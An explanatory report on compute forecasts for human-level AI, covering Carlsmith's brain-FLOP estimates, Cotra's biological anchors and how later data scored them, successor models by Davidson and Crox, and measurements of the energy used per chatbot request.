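The second method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate. Its older form comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the retina, the layer of tissue in the eye that does the first processing of an image. He assumed that its job was to detect edges and movement. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and he allowed ten detections per second for each:

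1e6 × 100 × 10 = 1e9 calculations per second

The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 and got 1e14 calculations per second for the brain.

Both steps are open to challenge. The retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, among other things. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But these networks predict when spikes occur, which may be more detail than vision requires.

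The scaling step assumes that computation is proportional to weight. Anders Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Moravec replied that neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Scaling by synapses gives a factor of 100,000 to a million. Carlsmith keeps the full range of factors, which gives brain estimates of 1e12 to 1e15 from Moravec's retina figure and 1e16 to 1e20 from the neural networks' figure. No factor corrects for the retina being more specialised than the rest of the brain and probably changing less with experience.

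Carlsmith also scales up from the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. He multiplies this by how much more computation a classifier would need to be as good as a person, then divides by the share of the brain that does this work. With a factor of 100 and a share between 0.01% and 0.1%, the result is 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Other combinations give results from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. He says his highest factor, 1,000, is "basically just pulled out of thin air".

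### Energy and communication

The third method uses physics to look for an upper bound. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. At body temperature it is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so:

20 / 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits erased per second, at most

An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one normally erases at least 8 bits. A computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore perform at most about 1e21 such operations per second. With today's multiplier circuits, which erase about 500 bits per multiplication, the maximum would be about 1e19.

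These limits apply to a computer that runs on 20 watts. They limit the FLOP/s needed to imitate the brain only under two further assumptions. The first is that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or uses as much energy as erasing one. The second is that one FLOP can replace each such operation. The first may not hold, because a computer can in theory do almost any calculation in reversible steps that erase hardly anything. Carlsmith still finds both assumptions plausible, partly because the brain seems to use far more energy than the physical minimum. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase one bit. He thinks the requirement is probably below 7e21 FLOP/s, but says physics does not provide a clean upper bound.

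The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. By one rough estimate, a V100 moves data about 10 times as fast as the brain does over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones. If the brain compares no better with a V100 in computing than in communication, then 1e14 FLOP/s, the speed of one V100, should be enough. Comparing memory instead gives a higher figure, because storing one byte for each synapse would take the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s.

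AI Impacts, a research group, used a different version of this method. It treated each signal across a synapse as one step of communication and multiplied the number of signals per second by the ratio of computation to communication in eight supercomputers. This gave an estimate of 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

### What the results support

| Method | Result in FLOP/s | Carlsmith's assessment |
|---|---|---|
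| Count signals across synapses | 1e13 to 1e17 | Plausible, and given the most weight |
| Scale up Moravec's retina figure | 1e12 to 1e15 | Incomplete, but perhaps a useful rough guide |
| Scale up neural networks that imitate the retina | 1e16 to 1e20 | Weak evidence for a higher number |
| Scale up an image classifier | 1e13 to 3e17 | Weak evidence that the first range is not much too low |
| Energy limit | 1e19 to 7e21 | Probably an upper bound, but not airtight |
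| Communication | 1e14 or less; 1e16 to 3e17 | Not checked, so given little weight |

The table contains far fewer independent estimates than rows, because the methods share inputs. The first method, some ways of scaling up from a brain region, and the AI Impacts calculation all use the number of neurons or synapses. The AI Impacts calculation measures communication with the same count of signals that the first method uses. The energy limit starts from a separate measurement, the brain's 20 watts, but Carlsmith trusts it partly because the other methods generally give lower numbers.

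Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a system needs more than 1e21. The first figure is a probable upper bound on the requirement, though people often quote it as the brain's computing power. Because he thinks the minimum is more likely than not below 1e15, his median estimate of it must also be below 1e15, but he doesn't say how far below. He does give 1e15 as a median, but only for the compute needed to run one particular type of brain model.

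The gap may be small for some tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the study, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. If so, a system that can do everything a person can could not use much less computation than the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

### What does the bound count?

The upper bound could arguably be tightened to 1e14 FLOP/s. The brain probably handles no more than 1e14 signals per second, and one FLOP per signal may be more than is needed if many neurons do redundant work. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card for home computers, is rated at 8.3e13 FLOP/s, so by this estimate it is almost fast enough to run a human-level system.

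The main objection is that brain activity is sparse. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and most are silent at any given moment. The card reaches its rated speed only on dense arithmetic, in which it multiplies whole tables of numbers, including the zeros. Suppose that it has to store ten table entries for every real synapse and go through the whole table 100 times a second. With 1e14 synapses:

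1e14 × 10 × 100 = 1e17 operations per second

This is 1,000 times the original bound because it includes multiplications by zero as well as the signals that occur. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that a model would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s if it updated every synapse once per millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives.

The estimate changes again if we account for how fast the card can read memory. If it has to fetch one byte for each signal, it must read 1e14 bytes per second, but it can read only about 1e12. The job would then take about 100 cards, however fast each one is at arithmetic. Carlsmith's figures leave out this limit because he assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

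The objection is weaker if the software doesn't copy the brain synapse by synapse. Where the brain uses 100 unreliable neurons to represent something, a program might store one number. The computation needed to simulate all 100 neurons would then be a poor guide to how much the task requires. Nobody understands the brain well enough to know how much of it a program could simplify in this way.

Both sides could accept that 1e14 useful operations per second are enough and still disagree about the graphics card, because they assume different levels of utilisation. In the dense example, utilisation is 0.1% (one useful operation in 1,000), so the chip needs a rated speed of 1e17 FLOP/s. Forecasters should therefore state whether a bound on "the FLOP/s needed" refers to useful operations or to the chip's rated speed.

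### How many systems could one machine run?

Forecasters use these figures to estimate how many human-level systems a company could run at once:

number of systems = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per system

The 290,000-chip machine from the earlier worked example performs 1e27 FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.2e20 FLOP/s. If each system needs 1e15 FLOP/s, the machine could run about 116,000 systems. It could run about 12 million at 1e13, 1,200 at 1e17, and none at 1e21. Because 1e15 has a better than even chance of being an upper bound on what one system needs, 116,000 has the same chance of being a lower bound on the number of systems. This lower bound assumes that the software exists and that the machine is as efficient at running systems as at training them.

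The other common approach counts tokens instead of using the brain. A model with 2 trillion active parameters uses 4e12 FLOP per token, so the same machine could generate about 29 million tokens per second. The forecaster then has to decide how many tokens per second equal one person. People type about 52 words per minute, or 1.2 tokens per second, and at that rate the machine could run 25 million systems. Allowing a generous ten words per second for everything a person reads, writes and thinks reduces this to 2.2 million.

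This treats a model's token as equal to a person's. A model that makes more mistakes and has to correct them might need 1,000 tokens where a person needs one. In that case, the machine could do the work of only 2,200 to 25,000 people.

Published estimates also vary widely. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, calculated that the computing power used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten tokens per second. He expected this to rise to 3 million and then 30 million copies over the next two generations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that companies might run the equivalent of 100 million people, assuming that better algorithms would keep the cost per token flat. Amodei expects millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

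All three estimates start with the chips a company has for its own models. A company whose systems could do any remote job would have good reason to rent many more chips, and might eventually use most of the world's supply. But a company that kept half its chips for training could run only half as many systems. Counting the equivalent number of human workers instead of systems would triple the figure, since software can work 24 hours a day and people work about eight.

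Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, makes a related estimate of how many digital minds there could be. He uses the term for AI systems with traits, such as stable goals or a consistent personality, that make them candidates for moral consideration. One of his two approaches projects the total capacity of AI chips, assigns part of it to digital minds, and converts that part into a number of individuals. The other adds up the likely demand for digital minds across different uses. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that covers several orders of magnitude.

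These numbers aren't comparable with the ones above, because a digital mind doesn't have to be as capable as a person. Even an unintelligent system can qualify if it has a coherent personality and learns from its surroundings. Shiller also counts individuals as users would see them, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to 100 people counts as 100. He expects demand to limit the total more than computing power does. If he is right, a more accurate estimate of the FLOP/s per system would not change his totals much.

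### Current models and the brain figure

Most current language models use less than 1e15 FLOP/s to write a single answer. At 100 tokens per second, Qwen3-8B uses about 1.6e12 FLOP/s, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2e13, and one with 2 trillion uses 4e14. Reaching 1e15 at that speed would take 5 trillion active parameters. Some of the leading companies' models, whose sizes are secret, could be closer to 1e15 than these examples.

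Comparing the total computation used for a task is fairer than comparing speed alone, because a model can work for longer than a person or run as many copies in parallel. One task Carlsmith listed in 2020 was getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, within six hours. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain would use about 2.2e19 FLOP in that time. With the same amount of computation, a model with 2 trillion active parameters could generate 5.4 million tokens, and one with 100 billion could generate 108 million.

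The leading models of 2026 can solve competition problems at this level. If a model with 2 trillion active parameters gets a perfect score using fewer than 5.4 million tokens, including any failed attempts, then the task requires less computation than a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in six hours. For the same to hold at 1e13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's first range, the model would have to use fewer than 54,000 tokens for the whole exam.

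A result like this would apply only to mathematics competitions. Carlsmith's figure is meant to cover every cognitive task that people can do, and some of those tasks may need much more computation than others. A model's failure at a task also doesn't show that it needs more FLOP/s, since it may lack the right training or enough memory.

Computers fast enough to meet the 1e15 FLOP/s figure already existed in 2020, but nobody had trained a human-level system to run on them. A V100 cost about $10,000 and performed 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performed 4e17 FLOP/s.

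## Forecasts scored against events: computation to train human-level AI

The earliest brain-based forecasts of human-level AI ignored training. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when someone could afford that much computation. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

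### Six anchors

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model learns about as efficiently as a person growing up | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of minutes to days | 3e34 | 30% |
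| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of weeks to years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts is enough. The weights are probabilities that rival hypotheses are true, so she averaged the distributions instead of multiplying them.

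The lifetime anchor, the simplest, starts with a brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, and so performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, reasoning that someone would have trained a transformative model if so little computation were enough. This moved the median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

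For the three neural network anchors, she used this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon × 1,700 × parameters^0.8

The last two terms give the number of data points, and the horizon is the length of each one in subjective seconds. She assumed the model runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, and has about 3e14 parameters. With a horizon of nine hours, the middle of the medium range, the formula gives 2e35 FLOP. Her median of 3e34 is about seven times lower because she drew the inputs from wide distributions instead of using single values.

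Most of the difference between these three anchors comes from the horizon. Cotra's case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected animals for this ability over many generations, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. But she also lists ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to bring good results later, and a model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's system learned to play the video game Dota well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about 20.

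A model may also need a mixture of horizons, in which case small changes in the mixture can greatly change the effective horizon. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. Cotra calculates an effective horizon of 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years, or about 150,000 times longer, if it is 20%.

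The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but lowers the parameter count to 7.5e8, because evolution searched over compact genomes rather than every possible wiring of a large brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model that compact. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long tasks.

### The evolution anchor

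The largest figure comes from three rough inputs. Neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 1e16 seconds. For the typical animal over that period she takes a nematode, a tiny worm. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she allows each worm 1e4 FLOP/s. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive at any time. Then:

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

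1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

Using worms to represent all animals is defensible. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each add up to 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' total, and people did not exist for most of the period.

Cotra treats this anchor as a probable upper bound. She thinks there is about a 90% chance that the amount of computation evolution used, or less, would be enough. She could see someone defending 75%, but not 50% or lower. One of her reasons is that AI had already learned skills such as recognising objects with a tiny fraction of that computation. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, which is what evolution used in a hundredth of a second at 1e25 FLOP/s. Evolution was also wasteful, because populations grew as large as their habitats could support, which was larger than a search for intelligence required,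 and luck often decided which animals survived.

The bound is also very loose. At the 2020 price of about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 1e41 FLOP would have cost 1e24 dollars, roughly ten billion times the world's yearly output. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review gives the anchor as 1e45 FLOP. That figure isn't Cotra's, but it matches a separate estimate that the researcher Ege Erdil made from the energy Earth receives.

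Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) refined Erdil's approach in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They assumed that the energy reaching Earth produced, on average, no more computation per joule than a human does. This gave an upper bound for evolution of 2e40 FLOP when they counted all the energy in a person's food, and 6e40 FLOP when they counted only the brain's energy.

Both results are close to 1e41 but support it only weakly, because they are upper bounds and 1e41 is a central estimate of what evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses by the same two methods are 2e37 and 9e37, at least a thousand times lower than Cotra's figure. Their bounds also depend on large reductions. Earth absorbs about 4e24 joules a year, or 4e33 over a billion years. A body that uses 100 watts to run a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s gets 1e13 FLOP from each joule, which would make the total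 4e46. Reaching 2e40 requires dividing that total by about two million, so the agreement with Cotra depends on how well that reduction is justified. They also needed an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s to convert joules into FLOP, as Cotra did.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a different problem, which is that anyone who repeated evolution on a computer would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation for two of his examples. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for the whole evolutionary period would take 5e27 FLOP, and running a machine that simulates the atmosphere would take 4e29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with a total of 1e41 FLOP.

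Still, a single game of Minecraft would hardly be large enough for 1e21 worms. The environment starts to matter once simulating it takes more computation than simulating the brains, which takes 1e4 FLOP/s per animal. A simulation that tracked what each worm touches and eats could easily exceed that. At the far extreme, a blogger estimated 1e60 FLOP by counting one operation per second for every atom involved. Including the environment could therefore add anywhere from nothing to nineteen orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail evolution needed. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to determine the necessary detail after about 20 hours of work.

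Erdil examined another reason 1e41 might be too low. People can only look back on evolution from a planet where it produced intelligence, so they can't tell whether that outcome was likely or a fluke. If it was a fluke, repeating evolution once would probably fail to produce intelligence. Erdil thought allowing for this would raise the anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, and possibly not at all.

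### One figure for the brain

Five of the six anchors, which together have 80% of the weight, use Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The lifetime anchor multiplies this figure by a billion seconds. The genome anchor and the neural network anchors multiply it by ten to get the speed of the model. The brain figure affects the neural network anchors twice, because Cotra also derives the number of parameters from the model's speed. If the brain figure were ten times lower, the lifetime and genome anchors would fall by a factor of 10 and the neural network anchors by a factor of about 63 (10^1.8).

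The evolution anchor uses a worm instead of a person but converts synapses into FLOP in much the same way. Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that the brain estimate affects all six anchors.

Cotra averages the anchors as rival distributions, each of which already includes the uncertainty about the brain. Treating them as six measurements of one quantity would have been a serious error, because the result would have looked far more precise than it was. But the anchors still can't be used to check one another. If Carlsmith's figure is badly wrong, most of the forecast is wrong in the same direction.

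### Scoring the growth rates

The second half of the forecast concerns how much computation people can afford, and it has already been tested against events. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, and that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Together, these trends imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. She also capped each trend. The resulting median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2031.

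A single line of arithmetic comes close to this date. The largest training run Cotra considered was AlphaStar's, at 1e23 FLOP, and the median of her most heavily weighted anchor is 3e34:

log(3e34 / 1e23) / log(2.5) ≈ 29 years

That gives 2049, counting from 2020. The match is partly luck, because her growth rates change over time and her median comes from the whole mixture, but it shows how much the result depends on the number 2.5.

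That number was much too low. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, compared the assumptions behind a successor to Cotra's forecast with data from Epoch AI. Physical computation in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year and methods had improved about threefold a year, so effective compute had grown about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's work to score Cotra's forecast in February 2026 and put the growth slightly lower, at 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the calculation above gives 11 years, or 2031, instead of 29 years.

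Alexander also writes that Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth a year, which would make the error after five years a factor of (10.7 / 3.6)^5, or about 230. But he also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation, so he may have copied it into the wrong place. With an expected rate of 2.5, the five-year error is a factor of about 1,400, or 2,500 if effective compute grew 12-fold a year. Cotra expected unusually fast growth in spending until 2025, so her error for those years was smaller than a steady rate of 2.5 would imply.

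Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from underestimating how fast training methods would improve. Alexander finds that they improved by about 200% a year, while she had expected about 30%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65. He also finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computation. She did not account for companies letting training runs last longer, which made a modest difference.

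Cotra based her 30% mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad and undefined goal. The factor of 65 is the product of 3.6 from her adjustment and 18 from the paper's estimate. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

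She had warned readers about this input. Of the model's four main components, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." But she didn't widen her range to reflect that. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the forecast was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of distributions. The forecast used distributions spanning many orders of magnitude for the brain anchors, but almost none for algorithmic progress, the input that turned out to be most wrong.

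The measured rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers define the gain from a new method as the factor by which it reduces the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The result depends on which abilities they choose. Crox notes that some improvements may help only one family of models, while others work better at large scale than at small. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the efficiency of matching earlier models' abilities improves 60-fold a year, although a comment on it points out that the data exclude many proprietary models whose computation is unknown. Threefold is a reasonable central estimate, but it isn't a direct measurement like a count of chips.

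### Davidson's successor model

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach. His model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research, which speeds up progress in chips and training methods. He used Cotra's method to estimate the training compute required for human-level AI, with a median of 1e36 FLOP. He also estimated that a system that can do 20% of economic tasks needs 100 times the effective compute of one that can do 1%, and that a system that can do all of them needs 10,000 times as much as the 20% system.

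Alexander says that Davidson's median date was 2043 and that putting in Epoch AI's numbers changes it to 2030. Crox's own account is less tidy. He starts from 2040, the date Davidson's model gave for AI that could do every economic task, and changes two things:

| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Corrected growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower computation requirement | 2032 |
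| Both changes | Late 2028 |

He then allows for slower growth in spending and averages over several scenarios, which gives about 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore explains only about half of the shift. The rest comes from cutting the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

Crox got the lower figure by anchoring his estimate to current AI systems instead of the brain, which has the advantage of starting from systems that exist. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimates to work out how much more effective FLOP they would need to do the rest. But he admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and that a value of 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially. The extra computation needed to go from 2.5% to 100% is also a judgement, made by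 Davidson, since nobody has observed it.

His scenarios show how much these two judgements matter. In the fast scenario, the 2024 systems could do 10% of research tasks and the remaining distance is short, so full automation is possible by the end of 2026. In the slow one, they could do 1% and the distance is long, so it happens around 2036. As of early December 2026, no AI system could do every economic task, so the fast scenario is almost ruled out, while the other two remain possible.

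### The dispute over the method

Yudkowsky's main objection was about methods rather than growth rates. He expected existing methods to fall short, so he saw no particular connection between the computation that new methods would require and the computation that brains or worms perform. He thought extrapolating from the methods of 2020 was like assuming that the chatbots of the 1960s would have matched GPT-3 given enough computing power. He also expected the new methods to arrive before 2050, because so many people were looking for them.

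Ahuja and Schmidt report one reply, that researchers tend to find good methods soon after they get the computing power to try them. If so, new methods still matter, but the growth of computation sets how quickly they arrive, so a forecast based on computation already accounts for them.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued more specifically that the core of the report, beneath its many anchors, was an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and that given this assumption almost any requirement would be met sometime this century. He added in passing that Cotra's forecast of training methods relied on one paper about image recognition.

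The arithmetic supports much of his case. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, each additional order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by 2.5 years, so the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor take about 33 years. At 10.7-fold growth, they take less than 13 years. The growth rate changes the date under every anchor, while a mistake in one anchor affects only that anchor's share of the forecast. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about the price of chips but right that one or two inputs largely determined the result. He also thinks the aside mattered more than the main argument.

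Alexander still defends the forecast in part. He argues that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed, and he hasn't yet seen the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. The extreme anchors also roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly change the date. He can't tell whether this shows that the method works or that Cotra was lucky.

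Alexander also uses newer evidence to judge the horizons. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. By early 2026 the best systems could do tasks of several hours and were approaching a day. Alexander concludes that this rules out the short-horizon anchor. That doesn't quite follow, because Cotra's horizon concerns how long the training tasks have to be, not how long a task the trained system can complete. A model that learned mainly from short tasks might carry out long ones by chaining steps together, which is one of the possibilities she described.

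In 2026, critics disputed Alexander's point about errors cancelling out. They argued that averaging several estimates helps if each is a sensible guess with some random error, but not if the method that produces the guesses has become disconnected from the subject. They took an anchor based almost entirely on worms as a sign that it had. An economist whose forecast balanced the arrival of aliens against the end of the world would not regain anyone's trust by pointing out that the two cancel. The critics also thought that recent models, which improve by generating long chains of reasoning before they answer, were the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander considers this change too small to count.

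The critics' objection about worms is weaker than their objection to the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra gave evolution 10% of the weight and used it mainly to limit how high the requirement could go, and a crude figure is good enough for that. The medium-horizon anchor carries the most weight, and its plausibility rests on the idea that an artificial network needs about as much computation as a brain. Nothing that has happened since 2020 tests that idea directly. The dates alone don't strongly support either side. If current forecasts are right, Yudkowsky was right to expect human-level AI sooner than 2050, but his reason was wrong if Alexander is right that no new paradigm was involved.

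### Two shorter estimates

Cotra's report runs to about 160 pages. Dewey (2021), in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, covered similar ground in ten. He started from budgets. The Large Hadron Collider costs about $1 billion a year to run, and the Manhattan and Apollo projects, scaled to the American economy of 2020, would have cost about $60 billion and $140 billion a year. He concluded that the largest future training runs might cost between $1 billion and $100 billion each. He expected a dollar to buy 1e19 to 1e23 FLOP eventually, compared with 1e17 in 2020:

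$1e9 × 1e19 = 1e28 FLOP

$1e11 × 1e23 = 1e34 FLOP

The largest run on record in 2026, at nearly 1e27 FLOP, used about a tenth of his lower figure. Its cost is not public, but the 290,000 chips in the earlier worked example would take 100 days to complete it, or about 700 million chip-hours. At $2.12 per chip-hour, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, the run would cost roughly $1.5 billion. If this is about right, the largest runs reached the bottom of Dewey's range of budgets within five years.

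The same calculation implies that a dollar now buys about 7e17 FLOP, seven times as much as in 2020. Dewey noted that this amount had grown tenfold every five to ten years, which would mean a factor of 4 to 16 over six years. His inputs have therefore held up well so far, but his totals remain untested because he was writing about the next 20 to 50 years. He also assumed no major improvement in training methods, so, as he said, his figures understate what a given budget would achieve.

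The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), worked from the size of the model. He guessed that replacing many human workers in remote jobs would take a model of 10 to 100 trillion parameters, at least 10 to 100 times the size of the models of the time. A larger model also needs proportionally more data, so the cost of training grows with the square of its size. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, he got:

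training cost ≈ $500 million × (trillions of parameters)²

Barak's formula gives a training cost of $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. At the chip price used above, training the smaller model on 20 tokens per parameter would cost about $18 billion. The formula is therefore about three times too high at more recent prices, which is a good result for a calculation that Barak himself presented as very rough.

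To estimate the cost of running such a model, he first divided a chip's speed by the number of parameters and got a million tokens per dollar for a trillion-parameter model. Measured speeds and OpenAI's prices suggested far less, so he cut the figure to 10,000. He then allowed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, to cover the model's reasoning as well as its output, and possibly several attempts. That came to $10 to $100 an hour per trillion parameters, so a 10-trillion-parameter model would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, too much for most jobs. As the hundredfold cut shows, an estimate based on peak chip speed gives only a lower bound on the cost of serving users.

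Barak's main claim, that 10 trillion parameters or more are necessary, can't be scored because the leading companies keep their models' sizes secret and size no longer indicates ability as directly as he assumed. One of his worries seems to have eased. He pointed out that a model with a 5% chance of error at each step is likely to go wrong within 20 steps (it would finish them without a mistake only 36% of the time). A system that completes tasks that take many hours must either make far fewer mistakes than that or correct most of them.

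### What events have not yet tested

Forecasts of growth rates can be scored against each new year's data, but estimates of the computation needed to train human-level AI can't be scored yet because nobody agrees on when a system will have reached that level. Cotra's threshold is an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, which she connects with economic growth about ten times as fast as before. Crox's is the ability to do every economic task. Barak lists four meanings of "artificial general intelligence", from passing intelligence tests to extreme scenarios such as consciousness and superintelligence, and a system could meet one years before another. Alexander calls Cotra's date wrong by comparing it with newer forecasts rather than with an event.

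Even a clear success would give only an upper bound on the computation required, and it would not show that the brain was a good guide to that amount.

Training runs that fail to produce the forecast AI can rule out low estimates of the computation required, though only gradually. The largest run of 2026 used nearly 1e27 FLOP. With methods improving threefold a year for six years, that is equivalent to about 7e29 FLOP with the methods of 2020, or some 70 times the lifetime anchor's median. No AI has yet had the impact that Cotra's definition requires, so much of the probability from that anchor, which had only 5% of the weight, now looks wrong, unless the newest models need more time to have their effect. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the short-horizon anchor's median of 1e31 FLOP is about one year away, and the medium-horizon anchor's is between four and five years away.

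## Measurements: the energy used by one chatbot request

Outsiders estimated how much electricity a chatbot uses to answer one request, and Google later measured it for its own chatbot. This makes the electricity used per request easier to check than the needs of human-level AI. It is measured in watt-hours (Wh), and a 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes.

*The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (Alex de Vries, 2023) is the source of the best-known early figure, about 3 Wh per request. De Vries relied on the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggested that OpenAI needed 28,936 chips to run ChatGPT. Running constantly at roughly 800 watts each, those chips would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, enough for 188 million requests at 3 Wh each.

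IT World Canada reported that De Vries also reached 3 Wh by multiplying Google's 2009 figure for an ordinary search, 0.3 Wh, by ten, because Alphabet's chairman had said that an AI search would probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary one. The match between the two results is weak evidence, because the chairman was talking about cost rather than energy and the search figure was 14 years old.

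### The estimate line by line

In February 2025, Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model:

2 × 100 billion active parameters × 500 tokens = 1e14 FLOP

1e14 FLOP ÷ (9.89e14 FLOP/s × 10% utilisation) ≈ 1 second on one H100 chip

1 second × 1,500 watts × 70% = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 Wh

The 1,500 watts include the chip's share of the power used by the server and the building. The 70% reflects that chips answering requests usually draw less than their maximum power.

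Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for several inputs. Its best guess for GPT-4o's total size was 200 billion parameters, but it used 400 billion and assumed that a quarter were active. It allowed 500 tokens per answer, although a study of chatbot conversations had found an average below 270. For the 70% figure, it also assumed a steady stream of requests with no quiet periods. With 50 billion active parameters and 270 tokens, and everything else unchanged, the result would be about 0.08 Wh.

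The 0.3 Wh estimate was therefore probably too high for a typical request at the time, but it isn't a firm upper bound. Epoch AI notes that other assumptions about model size, utilisation and answer length could lower it to 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh.

Utilisation is the roughest input. It is lower than in training because chips spend more time waiting for memory when they generate text. Epoch AI checked the 10% figure against the market price of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters. Any company can download it and sell access, so competition should keep the price close to the cost.

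Generating a million tokens with Llama takes about 8e17 FLOP. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour performs 3.6e18 FLOP per dollar at its full 8-bit speed, so a million tokens would cost 22 cents at 100% utilisation. The average price was $3.50, about 16 times as much, which implies a utilisation of about 6%.

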